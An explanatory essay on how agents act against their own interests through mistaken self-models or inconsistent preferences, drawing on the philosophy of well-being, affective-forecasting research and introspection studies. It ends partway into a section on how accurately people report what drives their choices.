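# Mistaken self-models and inconsistent preferences: two ways agents act against their own interests

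## What it means to act against one's own interests, and two ways to do it

An agent, which may be a person, an animal, a company or a computer program, acts against its own interests when it chooses an option that is worse for it than another available option. Many such choices come from ignorance of the world, as when someone drinks from a contaminated stream because she thinks the water is clean. But agents also choose badly when they know the relevant facts about the world. *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare* (Dalton and Ghosal, 2011) collects examples from earlier economic research, including people who save less than they would like, try to give up smoking and fail, or carry large balances on high-interest credit cards. Many of these people know the health risks of smoking or the interest rates on their cards.

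Two different errors can lead an agent to act against its own interests. It may be wrong about what it wants and make plans based on that mistake. Or its preferences may be inconsistent, so that it works today to undo what it worked to achieve yesterday. Better information about itself corrects the first error but may not resolve the conflict between its preferences.

### Preferences, and an agent's picture of them

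A preference is a disposition to choose or rank one option above another. It always belongs to some agent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* separates the claim that an agent prefers X to Y from the claim that X is better than Y. The definition doesn't require consciousness, so a chess program that reliably gives up a pawn to save a rook has a preference in this thin sense. *Preferences* reserves the strict sense of the term for creatures with states of mind, but allows that an observer can reconstruct a machine's preferences from its choices without claiming it has a mind. An agent's stated preference is what it says it prefers, and its revealed preference is what an observer infers from its choices.

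A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. On the modern understanding, the preferences come first and the numbers only record them. For any finite list of options, a utility function exists if the agent can compare every pair (completeness) and if, whenever it likes x at least as much as y and y at least as much as z, it likes x at least as much as z (transitivity). If an agent prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, no utility function exists, because x's number would have to be higher than y's, y's higher than z's, and z's higher than x's, which is impossible. Here, preferences count as inconsistent when no single stable ranking can represent them, either because they run in circles or because they change with the time of asking or the wording of the question.

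Many agents also have a self-model, a representation of their own preferences. A person uses hers when she predicts whether she will enjoy a holiday, plans a career, answers a questionnaire or tells an assistant what to buy. The self-model can be mistaken, because wanting something and believing that one wants it are separate states. In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt listed things that could be true of someone who wants to do something, including that he is unaware of the want or believes he does not have it. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* reproduces the list.

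Reflection means reconsidering one's preferences in light of the relevant facts and any conflicts between those preferences. A reflective preference is the one, if any, that an agent would hold afterwards.

### The flat-hunter

A woman looking for a flat scores each one out of ten for size and for commute, where a high commute score means a short journey. Flat A scores 9 for size and 3 for commute, and Flat B scores 5 for size and 8 for commute. A feature's weight is how much it counts in her choice. Her true weights are 0.3 for size and 0.7 for commute, and they show in her daily life, where she pays extra for the fast train and turns down invitations across town. But she thinks of herself as someone who needs space, so she believes her weights are 0.7 for size and 0.3 for commute. She enters those figures into a spreadsheet and signs for the flat with the higher total.

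By her self-model, A gets 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2 and B gets 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9. She takes A. By her true weights, A is worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.8 and B is worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.1. She has lost 2.3. (The size of the loss means something only if the scores measure amounts and not merely order. That she has the worse flat by her own weights needs only the order.)

A mistaken self-model does harm only when it changes the decision. The two flats score equally when size has a weight of 5/9, about 0.56. If she had believed the weights were 0.5 and 0.5, her self-model would still have been wrong, but B would have won by 6.5 to 6 and she would have moved into the right flat.

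The flat-hunter has no false beliefs about either flat, since she has measured the rooms and timed the journey. By contrast, the philosopher Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, being hard to digest, would make him worse. The fact he lacks concerns his own body, so "false belief about the outside world" is only a rough label for his trouble. Still, he knows he wants to feel better, and he is wrong about what will help. Telling him about the dehydration would correct his mistake. The flat-hunter would still sign for A even if she learned the thickness of every wall in both buildings, because she has the weights wrong.

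In a second case, she knows herself well, but her ranking of A and B changes with the day of the week. On Sundays she ranks A first for the year ahead, and on workdays she ranks B first for the same year. The tenancy starts in ten weeks, and until then the letting agency lets her swap her reservation for a fee of 50 euros each time. She starts with a reservation for B, swaps to A every Sunday, and swaps back to B every Monday. After ten weeks she has paid 1,000 euros for twenty swaps and holds the reservation she started with. Economists and philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

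The detail about the same year is essential, because a woman who wants to spend her Sundays in a large flat and her working weeks near the office has consistent preferences and simply wants two flats. Choices often look inconsistent until someone describes the options fully. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna declines the last apple in the basket when it is the only dessert, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. She is being polite. She treats taking the last piece of fruit and taking one of two as different acts, so her choices are consistent. The woman with the reservations is ranking the same two tenancies on both days, so a fuller description of her options would not make her preferences consistent.

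An accurate self-model can go with consistent preferences or with inconsistent ones, and so can a mistaken one.

| | Consistent preferences | Inconsistent preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-model right** | She knows that the commute matters most to her, takes B and keeps it. | She swaps twice a week and knows in advance that she will. |
| **Self-model wrong** | She believes that size matters most to her, takes A and loses 2.3. | She swaps twice a week and believes each time that she has made up her mind. |

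Even the woman who keeps swapping would benefit from self-knowledge. Suppose the agency offers unlimited swaps for a single payment of 200 euros. If she foresees that she will change her mind each Monday, she will accept and save 800 euros, but if she thinks every Sunday that the matter is settled, she will refuse and pay the full 1,000. Even with foresight, she still won't know which flat to live in. Present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever happens now, can put someone in either box on the right, depending on whether they anticipate it.

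The mistake in the lower left box is hard for an observer to detect because the choices look normal. A woman who scores every flat in the city with the wrong spreadsheet will still rank them consistently. Dalton and Ghosal describe a similar case. A drinker values alcohol at 1 and abstaining at 0, while being drunk is worth −2 to him and being sober 0. Drinking makes him drunk, so it gives him 1 − 2 = −1 in total, and abstaining gives him 0. But he decides as if his state of mind would stay the same whatever he did. If he assumes he will be sober, drinking gives 1 and abstaining 0. If he assumes he will be drunk, drinking gives −1 and abstaining −2. Drinking looks better under both assumptions, so he drinks and gets −1 when he could have had 0. Dalton and Ghosal point out that his choices can still pass the standard tests of consistency. His error is similar to the flat-hunter's, since he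 knows that he dislikes being drunk but doesn't take into account that drinking will make him drunk.

### Inconsistent, or only unexamined

Whether preferences are inconsistent is a separate question from whether they would survive reflection. The two are easy to confuse because reflection often begins when someone notices a conflict.

A person may have a consistent preference that they would give up with more experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age and has led a very sheltered life. He can remain a monk or leave the monastery to become a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what either job would be like, so he stays. His ranking of the options is not circular and may never waver, but he might reverse it after a summer of working as a gardener.

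The opposite case, in which preferences stay inconsistent after reflection, is harder to find, but there are candidates. Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", which *Preferences* retells, has a device in his body with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may leave it alone or turn it up by one setting for $10,000, and he may never turn it back. Each step adds a negligible amount of pain, but at the top of the dial he has $10 million and would gladly give it all up to be at 0 again. So he prefers each setting, with its payment, to the one before, but prefers the first to the last. He can know all of this on the first day and conclude that he should stop somewhere, but wherever he proposes to stop, one more step still looks like a good bargain.

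It seems better to leave open whether more reflection would make the self-torturer's preferences transitive, and to look at what agents do when they see the conflict. There is a strong tradition, especially in economics, of treating transitivity as a requirement of rationality, and someone who accepts it can reply that the self-torturer has not reflected enough. That may be right. But if reflection only counts as finished once the preferences no longer form a cycle, then reflective preferences are consistent by definition, and we learn nothing about how real agents would think.

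### What makes an option worse for the agent

So far "worse" has meant worse by the agent's own true weights. That is one standard among several, and it needs defending. Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good *for* someone, as distinct from what is morally good or beautiful. A gift to charity may be a good thing without being good for the giver. People also act on promises, traditions and moral convictions, so choosing less well-being for oneself is not necessarily an error. A parent who gives up sleep for a sick child, for example, has not misread her preferences.

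On the oldest account, a person's interests depend only on their experiences, and a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham, the most famous modern defender of this view, measured pleasure and pain by how long they last and how intense they are. Some economists have adopted a version of it, called experienced utility, as a measure of welfare that does not depend on choice, though Dalton and Ghosal note that economists have reached no consensus on what should replace choice. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you, for the rest of your life, whatever experiences you value most, such as that of writing a great novel, without your noticing anything wrong. Many people would refuse to plug in because they want to write the novel, not just have the experience of writing it.

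That response suggests that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, which is hard to believe if taken at face value. In the encyclopedia's example, a boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his head and wants, at that moment, to pull the trigger to spite her. Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life does not help much either. Derek Parfit imagines a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. An addict would satisfy thousands more desires than anyone else, but hardly anyone thinks this makes addiction a good idea.

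So most defenders of the view count only some desires. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) describes two ways to do this. One is to count the desires a person would have if she were better informed, and the other is to give priority to her desires about her own desires.

The appeal to information goes back to the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. His *Methods of Ethics* considers the proposal that a person's future good is what he would now desire if all the consequences of every course open to him were "accurately foreseen and adequately realised in imagination". Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) notes that Sidgwick did not ultimately accept a view of this sort, though it shaped much of what came later. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed that a desire should count if it persists when the person knows all the relevant facts and makes no logical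 mistakes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* objects that a crazy desire might pass this test. John Rawls had imagined a gifted person whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass on various lawns. Such a person may know that the count is useless, reason flawlessly, and go on counting. Intuitions divide on whether the counting is then good for them.

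Railton's version specifies more carefully whose wants count. Let A be an actual person, and let A+ be the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of his circumstances, his history and his own psychology. A's interests depend on what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were about to find himself in A's place. They don't depend on what A+ wants for himself, since he has no use for a glass of water or a dictionary. Lonnie's A+ would want him to drink clear fluids. James Griffin objected to simpler accounts that a fully educated Griffin might love caviar, but giving caviar to the actual Griffin would not benefit him. Railton's version answers this objection because an A+ who knows about Griffin's palate can take it into account. Because A+ knows A's psychology, the idealisation also removes mistaken self-models, so the flat-hunter's A+ would use the right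 weights.

Heathwood points out that the adviser, A+, might despise the ignorant person he used to be and wish him ill. One could stipulate that A+ wants only what is good for A, but that would make the definition of A's good circular. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a related dilemma about things that are good for their own sake: the account either struggles to explain why they should matter to the actual person or becomes circular.

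The appeal to desires about desires draws on Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain first-order desire. For example, a doctor might want to feel an addict's craving to understand her patients better, without wanting to take any drugs. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. His unwilling addict craves the drug and takes it, but wanted a different desire to move him all along. His "wanton" addict has the same craving but no view about whether it should move him. His willing addict is delighted to have the craving.

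Frankfurt was writing about free will, so applying his account to interests takes a further step. Scanlon, the Harvard moral philosopher, provides one by describing the unwilling addict's lack of freedom as bad from the addict's own point of view. On a standard built from that idea, an agent acts against its interests when it acts on a desire that it does not endorse. This standard has obvious appeal for anyone who has tried to stop smoking. But it implies that the willing addict is not acting against his interests, however miserable the drug makes him. It is also unclear why the higher desire should always win. Someone brought up to be ashamed of ambition may wish to be rid of it but be better off keeping it. Course notes from Pomona College question whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants, and why Frankfurt's account should stop at the second order.

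The choice of standard can change the diagnosis. Suppose the flat-hunter says that size should matter more to her than it does, because she would like to be someone who has friends to stay and doesn't count minutes. Then 0.7 and 0.3 accurately describe the preferences she endorses but not the ones she has. By the endorsement standard, taking A might not be a mistake.

### Whether reflection has one result

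The main objection to idealised desires is that the question of what an agent would want after ideal reflection may have no answer, or too many different answers. If a machine's designers wrote its goal into one identifiable place in its code, they could give it more knowledge and know that its goal hadn't changed. Nobody has found such a place in a human being. People's wants, habits, loyalties and opinions conflict, and reflection has to settle those conflicts before there is a final list of desires to consult. Facts alone may not settle them. For example, a woman who knows everything about two flats still has to decide how much an extra room is worth.

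If she reflects by trying both kinds of life, her decision may depend on which she tries first. If she begins with a year in the centre, she may come to find any long journey unbearable. If she begins with a year in the large flat, she may buy a piano, fill the spare room with visitors and never want to live in two rooms again. After two years she will have lived in both flats, but her weights may differ depending on the order.

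The correct way for her to reflect is hard to define. We could rely on her present opinions about how to reflect, but those may conflict too, and making them the standard would put them beyond criticism. We cannot appeal to the opinions she would hold after reflecting properly without first defining "properly". Her approval of the process afterward is not enough either, because someone who had been thoroughly brainwashed would also approve of the process.

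Railton anticipated part of this. He remarks in a note that reflecting on one's preferences tends to alter them. In another he suggests building up to A+ through small changes of belief, each with a fairly definite effect on desire, but concedes that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference, which he calls a big "if". He also accepts ties. If A+ finds several sets of wants equally good for A, then A has several equally good lives open to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that can be filled in exactly one way, gaps that can be filled in several ways, and gaps that cannot be filled at all. A person who has never thought about tea may discover on reflection that she likes it less than coffee, while someone who must choose between the extinction of the giant panda and the destruction of the pyramids may never form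 a preference, however long she thinks.

The objection seriously weakens the hope of a complete ranking of lives for each agent. It does much less to weaken the claim that agents make mistakes, because some mistakes do not depend on how the ranking comes out. The woman with the reservations ends up with flat B and 1,000 euros less than she had. On Sundays and Mondays alike, she would rather have B with the money than B without it, and neither more information nor any sane way of reflecting would change her mind. Unless she enjoys the swapping for its own sake, she will not be happier for it, and she has no desire to be a person who pays for nothing. She might choose different flats depending on how she reflected, but no way of reflecting would lead her to go to the agency twenty times.

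The woman with the spreadsheet is a less certain case. If the commute wears her down every day and she never disowns her wish for a short one, then taking A was a mistake whether we judge by experience, informed desire or endorsement. But she might get used to the journey, or the space might change her. When she signs the lease, she can only forecast how she will feel in a year.

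## Predicting one's own feelings: tenure, student housing and hungry shoppers

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast. People use these forecasts when they choose a career, a spouse or a flat. The forecasts are part of a person's self-model because they represent how much an outcome will please or hurt her. If she wants something because she expects to enjoy it, and then doesn't enjoy it, she has "miswanted" it. This can happen even if her preferences are consistent.

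Some miswanting comes from not knowing enough about the thing wanted. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, give the example of someone who expects a dog to be a companion that fetches the newspaper, but gets one that chews shoes. People also make mistakes when they know what is coming. They can generally tell whether an event will feel good or bad, but they tend to overestimate how strongly they will feel about it and for how long. Wilson and Gilbert call this the impact bias.

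### Academics awaiting tenure

Assistant professors at American universities work for some years before the university decides whether to give them tenure, a permanent post. Gilbert, Pinel, Wilson and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, sent questionnaires to current and former assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin. The 33 current assistant professors who replied predicted how happy they would be "in general", on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after getting tenure and after being refused it. The former assistant professors had faced the decision within the previous ten years, and 47 had received tenure while 20 had not. They rated how happy they were at the time of the survey.

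| | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 (25 people) |
| Refusal, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 (7 people) |
| Tenure, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 (22 people) |
| Refusal, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 (13 people) |

The forecasters expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points during the first five years. The actual difference between people who had been granted tenure and people who had been refused it was about 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The forecasts for years six to ten were about right. The forecasters knew they would get over a refusal, but they expected it to take longer than it seems to.

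The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Only seven people reported how they felt soon after being refused tenure, and their answers varied so much that their average has a standard error of about 0.75 points. Only a third of the current assistant professors replied. The forecasters were also different people from those who had been through the decision. As Gilbert and colleagues point out, academics who dread a refusal may work hardest to avoid one, so the people who were refused may be those who cared least.

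They dealt with this last problem by following the same people through an event that none of them could control. They approached 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost, had rated their happiness at 5.00 on election day and expected it to be 4.07 a month after a defeat, but it was 5.33. They also thought better of the winner, George Bush, than they had before. On election day they rated his promise as a governor at 2.93 out of 7 and expected their opinion to stay the same if he won, but a month later they rated it at 3.60.

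Gilbert and colleagues attribute this change of mind to a "psychological immune system", their name for the excuses and reinterpretations that help people recover from bad news. It works best when people don't notice it, so they leave it out when they predict their feelings. The researchers call this immune neglect. In one of their experiments, people who failed to get a desirable job were less upset ten minutes later if a single interviewer had turned them down than if a team had. One interviewer's judgment is easier to dismiss than a team's. People asked to predict their reactions did not foresee the difference.

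People also overestimate how much illness affects their mood. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) describes a comparison of dialysis patients with healthy people, in which both groups rated their mood on a scale from −2 to +2. The patients averaged 0.7 and the healthy people 0.8. But the healthy people thought their mood would be −0.4 if they were patients, and the patients thought theirs would be 1.2 if they were healthy.

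Immune neglect cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, people would predict their reactions to good news accurately, since nobody has to recover from good news. The students' predictions fit this pattern. Those without a partner predicted a happiness of 5.79 six months into a relationship, and those in relationships of up to six months reported 5.91. Students who had never been through a breakup predicted 3.89 for two months after one, whereas those who had broken up within the past two months reported 5.42. But the academics also overestimated how happy tenure would make them in the first five years, even though they had nothing to rationalise.

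### A housing lottery

Harvard assigns its first-year students by lottery to the houses where they will live for the next three years. In a 2003 study, Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert asked students before the draw how happy they would be a year later in a desirable house and in an undesirable one. The students predicted a large difference on a seven-point scale. A year later, as Wilson and Gilbert report, students in the two kinds of house were almost equally happy. The lottery makes this comparison cleaner than the one in the tenure study, because students could not choose houses that suited them.

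The students seem to have known what would make them happy during the year. According to The Harvard Crimson (2010), when researchers asked what mattered most for their happiness in a house, they named social life, community and relationships with roommates. But just before the draw, they gave much more weight to the buildings. Happier Lives Institute attributes this to an "isolation effect", in which people comparing options focus on the features that differ most, even if those features matter little.

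It is easy to misidentify the mistake here. If every house offers much the same social life, then a student who cares most about friends still has only the buildings to choose between, and she is right to prefer the better one. Her mistake is to expect the better building to make a big difference, when most of her happiness will come from things that all the houses share. She has correct beliefs about what matters to her and doesn't use them when she makes the forecast. (Whether people can correctly report how heavily they weigh each feature in an actual choice is a separate question.)

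The isolation effect is a special case of focalism, the tendency to think about one event or feature and forget everything else that will fill one's days. In a 1998 study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, people in California and in the American Midwest both rated their satisfaction with life at about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5. Both groups predicted that Californians would be about 0.6 points more satisfied. Californians did like their weather better, but weather was a small part of life. A study of football fans provides some direct evidence that focalism causes wrong forecasts. When researchers asked fans to think carefully about the other things that would demand their attention after a match, the fans predicted that the result would affect their happiness less.

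### Hungry shoppers

The academics and the students mostly expected to feel more than they did. People can also make the opposite mistake. Wilson and Gilbert note that shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, and that addicts who have just injected heroin underestimate how much they will crave it when they have none. In 2003, the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave the standard account of this error, which they called projection bias. People exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones.

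Suppose a tub of ice cream costs 5, and is worth 10 to a shopper when he is hungry and 2 when he is full. When he buys for another day, he forecasts the tub's value by giving a weight of 0.3 to how he will feel then and 0.7 to how he feels now. If he shops hungry for an evening when he will be full, he forecasts a value of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6, so he buys the tub and loses 3. If he shops full for an evening when he will be hungry, he forecasts 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so he doesn't buy it and misses a gain of 5. He can make these mistakes even if he knows the ice cream well and knows whether he will be hungry that evening.

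A passing state can also distort a forecast through memory. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) describes experiments in which Haggag and colleagues made some people thirstier than others before they tried a new drink. The thirstier people wanted the drink more on later occasions too. Haggag and colleagues also found that people who visited an amusement park in unusually good weather were more likely to return and to recommend it. In both cases, people seem to have mistaken the effect of a temporary condition for a lasting taste.

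### Whether the questions create the error

In a typical forecasting study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel in general some time afterwards. Later, the researchers ask how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the event. In 2012 the psychologist Linda Levine and three colleagues argued that many people misunderstand the first question. Having just imagined a lost election, for example, they take "in general" to mean "when I think about the election". Their forecast and later report are then about different feelings, and would differ even if they knew themselves perfectly.

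Levine's group tested this with American students before and after Barack Obama's victory in 2008. Students who later rated their happiness in general had predicted stronger reactions than they reported. Those who instead rated their happiness about Obama's election showed no such bias, and their forecasts correlated with their reports at 0.89, compared with 0.30 for the general question. When the researchers asked people how they had understood the forecasting question, between 57% and 81% had misread it, depending on the study and the wording. In an experiment on exam grades, the researchers asked students how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood before asking how happy they would be in general. This made the forecasts much more accurate, but students still overestimated their reactions somewhat.

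The group also pooled earlier studies and found the largest errors where researchers had asked about general happiness after a delay. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this meta-analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others and merged conditions that should have opposite effects. For the seven studies that asked people about the event itself right after it happened, Levine's group had calculated an average overestimate of about zero. Wilson and Gilbert recoded four of the seven and got an average of half a standard deviation. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered that even with the recoded numbers, the errors were larger for general questions asked after a delay.

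One point in dispute was whether two minutes counts as a delay, so Levine and colleagues ran a new experiment. One group read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Others read the article. Those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from the forecast. Those who first answered questions about the article, such as how well written it was, averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. People predicted their immediate feelings fairly well, but those feelings faded once they turned to something else.

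That result suggests the two positions are closer than their titles imply. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness, but they disagree about how well people predict what they will feel when thinking about the event. Levine and colleagues think that predicting those feelings matters more for decisions than psychologists have allowed. Bereaved parents may feel much as they did before on most days, but they still have good reason to keep their other children out of traffic. For a choice about where to live for three years, though, general happiness seems the better guide. The criticism does weaken the tenure study. Some of the academics whose predictions averaged 3.42 may have been saying how a refusal would feel whenever it came to mind, and we can't tell how many from the published numbers.

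A more recent study, Odermatt and Stutzer's *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?* (2020), avoids part of this problem. It used a survey that followed the same people over time and asked them to forecast their life satisfaction in five years. Because the forecasts concerned life as a whole, respondents had less reason to answer about the house alone. People who moved into a home they had bought did become more satisfied, but they systematically overestimated the long-term gain.

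### Wrong forecasts and costly choices

A wrong forecast, like the flat-hunter's mistaken weights, does harm only if it changes a choice. Most of these studies measure forecasts without showing that anyone chose badly because of them. The academics did not choose whether to receive tenure, a lottery assigned the students' houses, and nobody in the California study had to move.

Even the home buyers did not clearly act against their own interests. They expected too much from a very large purchase, but they were still more satisfied afterwards. Some would presumably have bought a cheaper place or kept renting if they had forecast correctly, but we can't identify them without knowing how satisfied they would have been if they had spent the money another way.

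Wilson and Gilbert describe a gamble that comes closer to showing that mispredicting feelings costs people money. Most people refused a bet with an equal chance of winning $5 or losing $3, which is worth $1 on average. They predicted that losing would affect them more than winning, but the losers were no more unhappy than the winners were happy. If people refused because of that prediction, they gave up an average of $1 because of a mistake about their own feelings. The experiment does not quite establish that this was their reason, since someone may refuse a bet out of habit or principle.

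Wilson and Gilbert also cite evidence that people are often happier with choices they cannot undo, because they work harder to see the good in them. People don't foresee this, so they tend to avoid binding commitments. Many pay more at shops that accept returns, though they would be more satisfied with clothes they had to keep. This is a better example of miswanting than the tenure study, because people pay for the option that makes them less happy. The example is less clear by the standard of informed desire, because a shopper might learn all this and still prefer to be able to return a sweater that doesn't fit.

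The projection studies also involve choices, but researchers would need to know whether the visitors enjoyed their return to the amusement park before concluding that the choice was bad.

### Why experience may not correct the forecast

Adults mispredict their feelings even after decades of disappointments and recoveries, partly because they misremember how they felt. In a study of kidney transplants that Happier Lives Institute reviews, patients expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 within a year, but their ratings implied an improvement of 15. They also remembered life before the transplant as much worse than they had rated it at the time, so a patient who compares her present life with that memory will think her forecast was more accurate than it was.

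People may also notice that they predicted their feelings wrongly but misunderstand why. Wilson and Gilbert's example is an employee who is transferred to an unattractive place, finds herself unexpectedly happy there, and credits God. She has learned nothing about her own ability to recover, so she will probably dread the next transfer just as much.

Heidhues and colleagues model this kind of learning mathematically. Their agent has a fixed, mistaken view of his motives. He remembers what he did but not what prompted him, and he infers his reasons from his actions. He otherwise reasons perfectly. In their main example, which concerns present bias, a student thinks parties are fun now but harmful later, and he gives the harm less weight than he believes he does.

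The following numbers illustrate a simple case of their model. An average party gives the student 6 units of fun and does 4 units of harm later. Each extra party in a month also takes more of his time than the last, so the number he attends equals the fun he expects per party minus the harm he takes into account. He would like to count all the harm, which would mean going to 6 − 4 = 2 parties a month. He thinks he does, but he counts only half and goes to 6 − 2 = 4. In estimating the fun, he gives equal weight to his general belief about parties and to how promising this month's invitations look.

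Suppose he begins with the correct belief that parties are worth 6. He expects to go to two and goes to four. Later he remembers the four parties but not how the invitations looked. He is sure he subtracted the full harm of 4, so he reasons that he must have expected 8 units of fun per party. His general belief was 6, and 8 is the average of 6 and 10, so he infers that the invitations must have looked like 10. He concludes that parties are more fun than he had thought.

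| His belief about the fun of parties | Parties he expects to attend | Parties he attends | Fun he infers from his attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

As his belief rises, he goes to more parties, since he now expects more fun from each. He stops revising the belief when it reaches 10, because he then attends the six parties he expects to attend, and the belief he already has explains his attendance. Heidhues and colleagues call such a belief a self-observation equilibrium. If the agent acts on it and then interprets his actions through his mistaken self-view, no other belief explains them better. In their formula, the mistaken belief equals the true fun plus (B − b)h / (1 − w), where b is the share of the harm he really counts, B is the share he thinks he counts, h is the harm, and w is the weight his general belief gets in his expectations.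 For the student this gives 6 + (1 − 0.5) × 4 / (1 − 0.5) = 10.

If an observer tested his self-knowledge at this point by asking him to predict his attendance, his answer would be correct. But he attends six parties. Even a student who counted only half the harm would attend just four if he knew how much fun they really were. He now goes too often both by the standard of his impatient, party-going self and by that of the patient person he thinks he is.

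If exams raise the harm of each party from 4 to 6, he expects to cut back from six parties a month to 10 − 6 = 4. But he counts only half of the increase, so he attends five. If the higher harm lasts, he will again explain why he goes out so much by deciding that parties are more fun than he thought. With these numbers, his belief about the fun eventually reaches 12 and he is back to six parties a month. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that smokers may respond to health warnings similarly, cutting down less than they expected and then deciding that smoking must do them more good than they had realised.

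They prove that in a broad class of problems, where the agent is learning how much of something to do, a mistaken view of his motives always makes him worse off, judged by the motives he wishes he had. When he is deciding when to do something, such as whether to work today or later, the mistake can help or harm him. The proof assumes that he never revises his view of himself, which is a strong assumption because people do sometimes conclude that they are impatient or vain. But he can keep his mistaken view without being stupid or ignoring evidence. In one version of the model, he has direct access only to an inclination and never to the reasons behind it, so nothing he observes has to contradict his view of himself.

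The remedy depends on which part of the forecast is wrong. The football fans improved their predictions by thinking about the rest of their week. Someone considering dialysis or a move to California can ask people already on dialysis or living there how they feel, though Wilson and Gilbert doubt that there is an easy general cure. The student needs to learn that he counts only half the harm. He could then work out from his attendance that parties are worth 6, and he would go to four a month instead of six. But beforehand he would still want to go to only two, because correcting his mistake about himself doesn't change the fact that he wants different things before the party and on the night.

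## Reporting what one's choices depend on: people and language models tested alike

The student who goes to too many parties is wrong about his own motives, since he believes he counts all the harm the parties do but counts only half of it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that such mistakes are normal. In their view, people have little access to the mental processes behind most of their choices, and when asked for their reasons, they come up with a plausible explanation, much as a stranger would. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that the position could have influenced them.

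In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but on a few trials used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the face they had rejected had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

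These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with what they chose. The experiments are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the situations were designed to elicit such mistakes. To measure how accurately people usually explain their choices, a researcher has to know what each person's choices depend on, which requires observing many choices by the same person.

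### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had American adults each make 100 choices between pairs of options, shown side by side in a table of nine attributes. In two of the studies the options were homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, scored on attributes such as plot and dialogue, and each participant had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

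The researchers then estimated the weights that best predicted each person's choices. If someone nearly always takes the larger home and ignores the kitchen, size gets a weight near 1 and the kitchen a weight near 0. An attribute that puts people off, such as traffic, can have a weight as low as −1. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between these fitted weights and the reported ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of weights rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

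| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for observers | about 0.63 | no observers | about 0.32 |
| People who correctly reported their method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

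The second row matters because about half of the people choosing homes looked at a single attribute, and they only had to remember which one. But people with more complicated preferences were also accurate. Before publishing, Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision-making researchers and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean guess was 0.44, and the highest guess, made by three of them, was 0.80.

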